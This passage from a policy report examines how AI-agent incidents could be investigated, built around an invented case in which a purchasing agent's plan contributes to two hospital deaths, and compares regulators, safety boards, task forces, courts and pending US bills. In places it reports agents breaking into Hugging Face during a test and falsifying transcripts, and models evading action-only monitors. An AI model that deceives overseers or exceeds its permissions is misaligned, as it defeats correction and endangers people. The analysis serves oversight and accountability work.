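This evidence has limits. AISI's tests of control used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI describes its own measures as imperfect. Both organisations also focused mainly on catching an agent in time to stop it. AISI found that recent models more often went undetected by monitors with access only to their actions, but an investigator, unlike such a monitor, already knows that something went wrong, has weeks to study it, and may be able to obtain other companies' records.

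Investigators should therefore treat a chain of thought like a diary, which can be useful evidence but may be inaccurate. Reasoning that fits the agent's later actions is valuable, particularly if removing it in a replay changes what the agent does. But the bank's and utility's own records should take priority in establishing what happened, especially since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their transcripts. If investigators found no relevant reasoning, they could still identify which instructions and permissions made the harm likely. That would be enough to improve the product, but perhaps not to show that the agent had recognised the danger.

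### Duties to keep the evidence

American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. The hospital group would probably expect one soon after two unexplained deaths. The vendor and the developer might not expect one for months, because nobody would have told them about the deaths. By then, automatic deletion could have removed the agent's plan without anybody breaking the law.

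In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to hold drills and to decide in advance which signs indicate a control incident or near miss and how to score its severity. They also advise companies to keep evidence, and to verify and strengthen containment before restarting their agents. A company that followed this advice would be less likely to do what OpenAI did in July, when it lost the agents' earlier messages and soon resumed the experiments.

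Some of the advice could hinder investigators unless companies apply it carefully. The three agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computer systems that a company discards after one task. This makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for later agents to find, but it can also destroy the record of what the agent did. Before discarding a system, companies would need to copy its logs to separate storage that the agent could not reach.

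A hospital group could use most of this voluntary guidance, but probably has nobody whose job is to read it.

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would create a legal duty to preserve forensic records. Lieu's office said the aim was "so we actually learn from failures". *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a requirement to keep model weights and telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, for investigators.

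The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower than those descriptions suggest. Companies would have to preserve weights and telemetry only after the homeland security secretary decided that a covered incident had occurred and issued an emergency order. The bill would not require them to keep anything during the period of up to 15 days they have to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or during the secretary's required consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence that follows.

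Once the secretary issued an order, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, so the company could not let logs expire in the meantime. Disobeying could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Transocean's long dispute with the Chemical Safety Board shows why such a rule is useful.

The bill's definition of an incident could cover the hospital case, even though two deaths are well short of its threshold of ten, because it also covers a "loss-of-control scenario". This includes an AI system that pursues an unintended goal and disobeys its operator in a high-stakes setting. Selling ward cooling despite an instruction to protect patient care might well qualify, although the vendor could reply that saving money was the goal the hospital group had set.

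The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

The bill also covers too few companies for the hospital case. It applies to businesses that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, which would include a leading developer but probably not the vendor or the hospital group. An order could therefore require the developer to save the model for replay without stopping the vendor from deleting the only copy of the agent's plan. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. A new version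 could cover more companies.

A better rule would take effect automatically when any company in the chain learned that an agent might have contributed to a death, a serious injury or a major disruption. That company would stop deleting the relevant logs and tell the others to do the same. The developer would keep the exact model version, the vendor its scaffolding and system prompt, and the hospital group its permissions and approvals. The bank, utility and distributor would keep records of what the agent had requested and how their systems had responded. None of them would have to give anything to an investigator at that stage, so they could preserve the evidence before anyone decided who would lead the investigation.

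Insurers could introduce part of this without waiting for Congress. Trout and colleagues want them to require logs of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A vendor that needed insurance to sell to hospitals would have a strong reason to comply. But Trout and colleagues also warn that, in cyber insurance, companies sometimes bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurance contract could make a vendor keep its logs without ensuring that the patients' families or other hospitals learned what they contained.

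## Who leads, who can compel evidence, and how each model handles the hospital case

Keeping evidence helps only if somebody has a reason to ask for it and the legal power to get it. In the hospital case, the bank and the utility would each see a minor problem, and the hospitals would see a serious one that a drug shortage and a heatwave seemed to explain. No American law specifies who should lead an inquiry into all three problems.

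### What would trigger an investigation

Most regulators learn about incidents from companies, which must report harm once it reaches a certain size or fits a certain description. The hospital case would not trigger most of these rules. A US bank must notify its federal supervisor within 36 hours of a computer incident that materially disrupts its services, but one customer's failed payments would not count. The power shortfall was about a twentieth of the threshold in NERC's emergency reporting standard. Drug manufacturers must warn the FDA about interruptions in the supply of certain important medicines, but a distributor need not report that it cancelled one customer's order. Many states require hospitals to report listed events, such as surgery on the wrong patient, but a drug that never arrived does not clearly fit the list.

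These thresholds save regulators from reading thousands of trivial reports, but together they can miss harm that is large in total. Suppose 30 hospital groups had bought the same purchasing agent, and it had made the same plan for each during the heatwave. The total would be 60 deaths and a 150-megawatt shortfall, but each group would know only about its own two deaths and five megawatts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to "a single incident" in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, so the developer could argue that these were 30 separate incidents.

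Public health officials handle this problem by looking for links between cases as well as the number of cases. PulseNet, a network of US laboratories, compares the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients in different states. In September 2006, Wisconsin and Oregon each noticed a small cluster of E. coli infections. The fingerprints matched, patients in both states had eaten fresh spinach, and federal officials warned the public within about a day. The outbreak eventually had about 200 confirmed cases in 26 states.

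An agent's equivalent of a fingerprint would be a record of which product and model acted. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have NIST collect voluntary reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers, and link all reports about the same event. The hospital case would probably qualify, because the bill covers any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. NIST would also have to identify causal factors, including how people deployed and operated the system. But the bill gives NIST no power to demand the evidence it would need, and NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

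The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, describes a cheaper method in which regulators could add standard AI codes to the reporting forms they already use. Either method works only if the person filling in the form knows an agent was involved, but the utility in the hospital case saw what looked like an ordinary instruction from a customer. Agents would probably need to identify themselves to the systems they use, so that the bank's records and the utility's contained the same product name.

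A single place to report incidents would also help. Wei and Heim describe the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of events such as environmental damage and railway accidents and passes them to the relevant agencies. A hospital pharmacist who called a similar centre about the antibiotics would not have to work out whether to contact a drug regulator, a bank supervisor or a software specialist.

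Congress could instead base the trigger on how a model behaves. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report a model that tries to deceive its operators or get around safeguards. It would also cover some serious near misses in which the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent harm, which is a sensible way to learn from lucky escapes. However, the hospital's agent used valid permissions and may never have deceived anybody. Only developers would have to report, and this developer would not know about the antibiotics.

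Small drafting choices can greatly affect what companies report. Wei and Heim cite a study of state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

A rule that covered the hospital case would probably need to apply to any death or serious injury to which an agent may have contributed, and to unexplained problems in two sectors that involved the same agent. None of these bills contains one. Such a rule would produce many false alarms, so investigators would need to be free to close most cases after a few phone calls.

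### Laws that keep the evidence apart

Several US laws limit what agencies can tell one another. These laws would hinder a task force, whose members pool information they already hold, more than an investigator that could demand records directly from the companies.

Patient privacy, which looks like the hardest of these limits, has well-established exceptions. Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally stop hospitals from disclosing identifiable information without the patient's permission. Hospitals can show records to agencies that oversee health care, such as the state health department, and to agencies that issue a subpoena while investigating a possible violation of the law. A safety board would fit neither description. But hospitals can also disclose records to a "public health authority" with a legal mandate to prevent injury, and the NTSB's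 regulations describe the agency as one. Congress could give an AI board the same status with a one-sentence provision. The exception extends to an authority's contractors, so METR's researchers could read the charts while working for the board, but not while visiting a developer at its invitation.

Banking secrecy covers examination reports and supervisors' letters, which belong to the supervisor and which a bank cannot show to outsiders without the supervisor's permission. The records of the 212 postponed payments are the bank's own, so an investigator with compulsory power could demand them. Another law restricts federal access to bank customers' records, but it protects individuals and small partnerships and would not cover a hospital company. An investigator would need the bank's supervisor, the OCC, mainly to learn whether examiners had already criticised the bank's payment controls.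 The OCC can choose whether to release examination material, but a statute could require it to do so in confidence and let the bank keep any legal privilege it had.

For electricity, FERC can restrict access to details that would help somebody attack the grid. It can share them with people who have a legitimate need and sign a nondisclosure agreement, so this rule would probably slow an investigation but not stop it. A separate law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials generally cannot use that information to regulate the company, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. If the utility had given the department an analysis of its demand-reduction scheme, an investigator would need an exception for finding the causes of accidents, or would have to get the same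 facts from the utility.

Trade secrets matter most for the agent's plan. A federal employee who discloses one without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, so an AI board would need explicit permission to publish, as the NTSB has. Sharing evidence between agencies is also difficult. The FTC can give subpoenaed documents to other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them for law enforcement, but a safety board is not a law enforcement agency. If the FTC already had the vendor's test results, the board might have to demand them again from the vendor, unless Congress added the board to the list of permitted recipients.

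Confidentiality clauses are a further barrier. According to The Future Society, they typically stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say the harm began elsewhere. These clauses cannot defeat a valid subpoena, but they can stop a vendor from helping investigators voluntarily. Congress could make them unenforceable when a company gives evidence to an official investigator.

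Moran's bill contains a partial answer. The Commerce Department could share developers' reports with other agencies, including law enforcement, and any of them could use the reports to prevent further harm. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Evidence from other sources would remain usable. This resembles the protection that safety boards offer, but it covers only the developer. If a developer reported that the hospital group had set reckless permissions, a regulator could apparently use the report against the hospital group. The bill also includes subpoena power, but only to establish whether companies have complied with its requirements, such as reporting on time. Commerce could not use that power to find out why the agent had sold the wards' cooling.

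### How aviation decides which country leads

Aviation has had a rule for decades about which country leads an accident investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, gives the lead to the country where the accident happened, called the "State of Occurrence". That country must notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, as well as the airline's home country. Each can appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from companies such as the manufacturer. The representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can also send an expert.

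The lead country can delegate the investigation. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, because most of the victims were Dutch.

Countries that take part in the same investigation can still disagree about its findings. When an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 people, Ethiopia led the investigation. The NTSB took part because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. It used what it learned to make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration that September, more than three years before Ethiopia's final report. The NTSB then complained that the report contained too little about the crew's performance, and published its own comments because Ethiopia had not attached them. Joint participation therefore led to both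 an early warning and a public disagreement, which is probably better than one country investigating alone.

To apply Annex 13 to an agent, somebody would have to decide where the incident occurred. Suppose the hospital group were Canadian, the developer American and the vendor German, with the agent running on servers in Ireland.

Server location is a poor basis for deciding which country leads. A cloud host can move work between countries in seconds, and a company could choose a country with weak investigators. Irish officials would also have little reason to know about the wards. The deployer's home country makes more sense here because the hospital group and the patients are both in Canada. But agents can also harm people with no connection to the deployer, and under that rule OpenAI's home country would investigate OpenAI's break-in even if every victim had been abroad.

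The country where the harm happened should probably lead the investigation. If several countries suffered harm, the one with the most serious harm could lead or delegate to another. The other roles would translate roughly as follows, although this is an inference and no treaty establishes it.

| Role under Annex 13 | Equivalent for an AI agent | In the Canadian version |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence, which leads | Country where people suffered the harm | Canada |
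| State of the Operator | Deployer's country | Canada |
| State of Design | Developer's country | United States |
| State of Manufacture | Vendor's country | Germany |
| State of Registry | None, because countries do not register agents | |
| Any other country with relevant information | Country that hosts the servers | Ireland |

Under Annex 13, the country that registered an aircraft leads the investigation if investigators cannot establish that the accident happened in any country's territory, for example because the aircraft vanished over an ocean. Agents have no registry, so the developer's or deployer's country would have to fill that role.

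A more serious difference is that the country where an aircraft crashes usually has the wreckage and the flight recorders, so the right to lead comes with most of the physical evidence. In the hospital case, Canada would have the patients' charts and perhaps the hospital group's copy of the log, but the model would be in the United States and the vendor's records in Germany. Canadian investigators could ask for the evidence held abroad, as Dutch investigators asked Citrix, but they might not qualify for help under legal assistance treaties, which mainly serve prosecutors in criminal cases. An Annex 13 for agents would therefore need to require the developer's country to obtain and share the evidence, as well as entitle it to send a representative.

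### The EU's single entry point and the Paris Call

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting incidents, an online service that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run. A company would submit information once, and the service would send it to the authorities responsible under several laws on cybersecurity, personal data, digital identity, financial firms and critical services. This would be useful if an agent caused a hospital outage and a data breach at the same time.

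But the proposal's list of laws did not include the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The service would also leave most existing reporting thresholds in place, so a bank that did not have to report the postponed payments before would still not have to. If the hospital and the utility both reported, their reports would go to separate authorities, none of which would automatically become the lead. The single entry point could make connections much easier to notice, but only if someone were assigned to look for them.

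The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is non-binding and includes signatories from outside Europe. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives a different list, attributed to the Canadian prime minister's office, of six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration was open to new signatories. Neither list includes the United States.

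The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently and promptly sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But they go no further towards a joint body than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not say which country should lead an investigation or what it could demand from a company abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power.

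That criticism is fair, but a shared classification would still be useful because countries cannot match reports that describe the same event in different terms. In the Canadian version of the hospital case, OpenAI or Anthropic might feel some pressure to help if it had supplied the model, but neither the American government nor the vendor would have promised anything.

### The hospital case under each model

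This section compares the five models by adding a few more invented facts to the original American case. On day 15, a state health inspector starts investigating the two deaths. On day 20, the inspector learns that the distributor cancelled the antibiotics over an unpaid bill, and that a purchasing agent had postponed the payment. The vendor has the only complete copy of the agent's plan and deletes its logs after 30 days, so the plan will disappear on day 31.

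If the state left the case to existing regulators, the inspector could demand the hospital group's records and would probably find that nobody had reviewed the agent's permissions. That finding would be useful, and the health department could require changes. But the inspector would have no obvious power over the vendor and would have to persuade the FTC or the state attorney general that the vendor might have broken the law, and eleven days is not long for that. The bank's supervisor and FERC might never open an inquiry.

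A safety board would do much better if Congress had given it power over every company in the chain. The inspector could call the board on day 21, and the board could order the vendor, the developer, the cloud host and the hospital group to stop deleting records the same day. Its staff could then read the plan and ask the utility why its scheme had accepted hospital ward cooling. The main danger is that the board would decline the case, because two deaths at one hospital group might not seem important next to its other work.

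A task force would probably form too late. The governor would need to believe by day 30 that two deaths, a late payment and a small power shortfall added up to something unusual. If the governor acted on day 60, the task force could still combine records from the bank, the utility and the hospitals into a good account of everything except the plan.

Outside researchers could give the best explanation of step 2 if the developer learned about the case and invited them, and if the vendor shared the log. But the inspector has no duty to contact the developer, and the vendor's lawyers might not want anyone to contact it.

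The families' lawyers could eventually reach almost every company involved, but they would start with the hospital group. A lawyer who wrote to it on day 25 might get its records preserved without knowing that the vendor existed. An experienced lawyer would ask which software had placed the orders and write to the vendor too. The lawsuit could take years, but no other model would offer the families compensation.

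| Model | Who opens the inquiry | What it can demand, and from whom | What it would miss | Who explains the model's conduct | Who assigns responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | State health department | Records from the hospitals; other regulators could demand them from the bank and the utility | The plan, and probably the link to the power shortfall | Probably nobody | Each regulator, within its own sector |
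| Safety board with a new statute | The board, after the inspector's call | Logs, documents and testimony from every company in the chain | Everything, if it declines the case; otherwise fairly little | Its own experts, with the developer's help | Regulators and courts, in separate proceedings |
| Task force | The governor or the president | Whatever its members can already demand, mostly from companies they regulate | The plan, if it forms after day 30 | A specialist on loan from NIST | Its member agencies, separately |
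| Outside researchers | The developer | Nothing; they see what the developer agrees to show | Most of what happened at the hospitals, bank, utility and distributor | The researchers | Nobody |
| Courts and enforcement agencies | The families or an attorney general | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim, from almost any company | Causes that do not affect the claim, and anything a settlement keeps secret | Experts for each side | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle |

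The comparison depends partly on the invented dates. If the vendor kept its logs for a year, a task force or a lawsuit would have a much better chance of seeing the plan, and the safety board's advantage would shrink. The board would still be the only body in the table with both a duty to find causes in every sector and the power to demand the evidence.

### Combining the models

The models in the table have different gaps, so several proposals combine two or more of them. Participants whose views The Future Society summarised suggested that national AI safety institutes should supply technical expertise while regulators enforce the law. They thought the institutes should not enforce it themselves, because developers give them early access to models voluntarily and might stop if they did.

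A natural extension of that idea, though an inference, is a permanent technical team that a lead regulator could borrow. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already lends epidemiologists in a similar way. A state health department that cannot explain an outbreak can ask for them, and they do much of the technical work while the state stays in charge. In the hospital case, NIST specialists could likewise work for the state health department.

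This design needs little new law, but the team would have only the lead regulator's powers. If the health department could not compel the vendor to hand over the plan, its borrowed experts could not read it. Developers might also become more careful about what they showed the team once its members had accompanied a regulator.

The main alternative is a board that finds causes while regulators and courts deal with liability. Dixon and Frase's proposal for an independent investigating agency is similar, and Wei and Heim argue that learning and accountability may require separate systems. This design is the strongest for the hospital case because the board could follow the causes into every sector while the families pursued compensation and the health department dealt with the hospitals. It is also the most expensive. Companies would face two or three sets of investigators asking for the same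 files, and Congress would have to decide who got them first.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed starting with a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, costing about $10 million to $25 million a year. Its staff could follow up credible reports and pass incidents to offices such as CISA, the Justice Department and the FTC. The hub could also connect the hospital's report with the utility's, which is no existing body's job. But companies might not use it. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's.

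The summer's break-ins have strengthened the argument for compulsion. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents (quoted in LawAI, 2026). This would fix the railway problem for developers. In the hospital case, the reporting duty would also have to cover the vendor and the hospital group, which would learn of the harm first.

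These designs could also work together in a way that none of the proposals describes. A hub would look for connections between reports, and a small board would investigate the few cases that seemed most likely to teach something new. When the board declined a case, it would still order the companies to keep their records, and it would lend two or three analysts to whichever regulator took the lead. This would address the board's biggest weakness in the hospital case, because the health department could get expert help even if two deaths were too few for a full investigation.

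Until Congress creates such a board, agencies could at least agree in advance on which of them will lead. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents is a partial precedent. It put the Justice Department in charge of pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, but it gave no one the job of explaining the cause. An agreement on AI agents could give that job to the agency with jurisdiction over the most serious harm, with deaths ranked above financial losses.

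In the hospital case, the state health department would then lead, NIST would supply the specialists, and the state attorney general would demand the plan from the vendor. The attorney general would still need to suspect a violation of state law and act before day 31.
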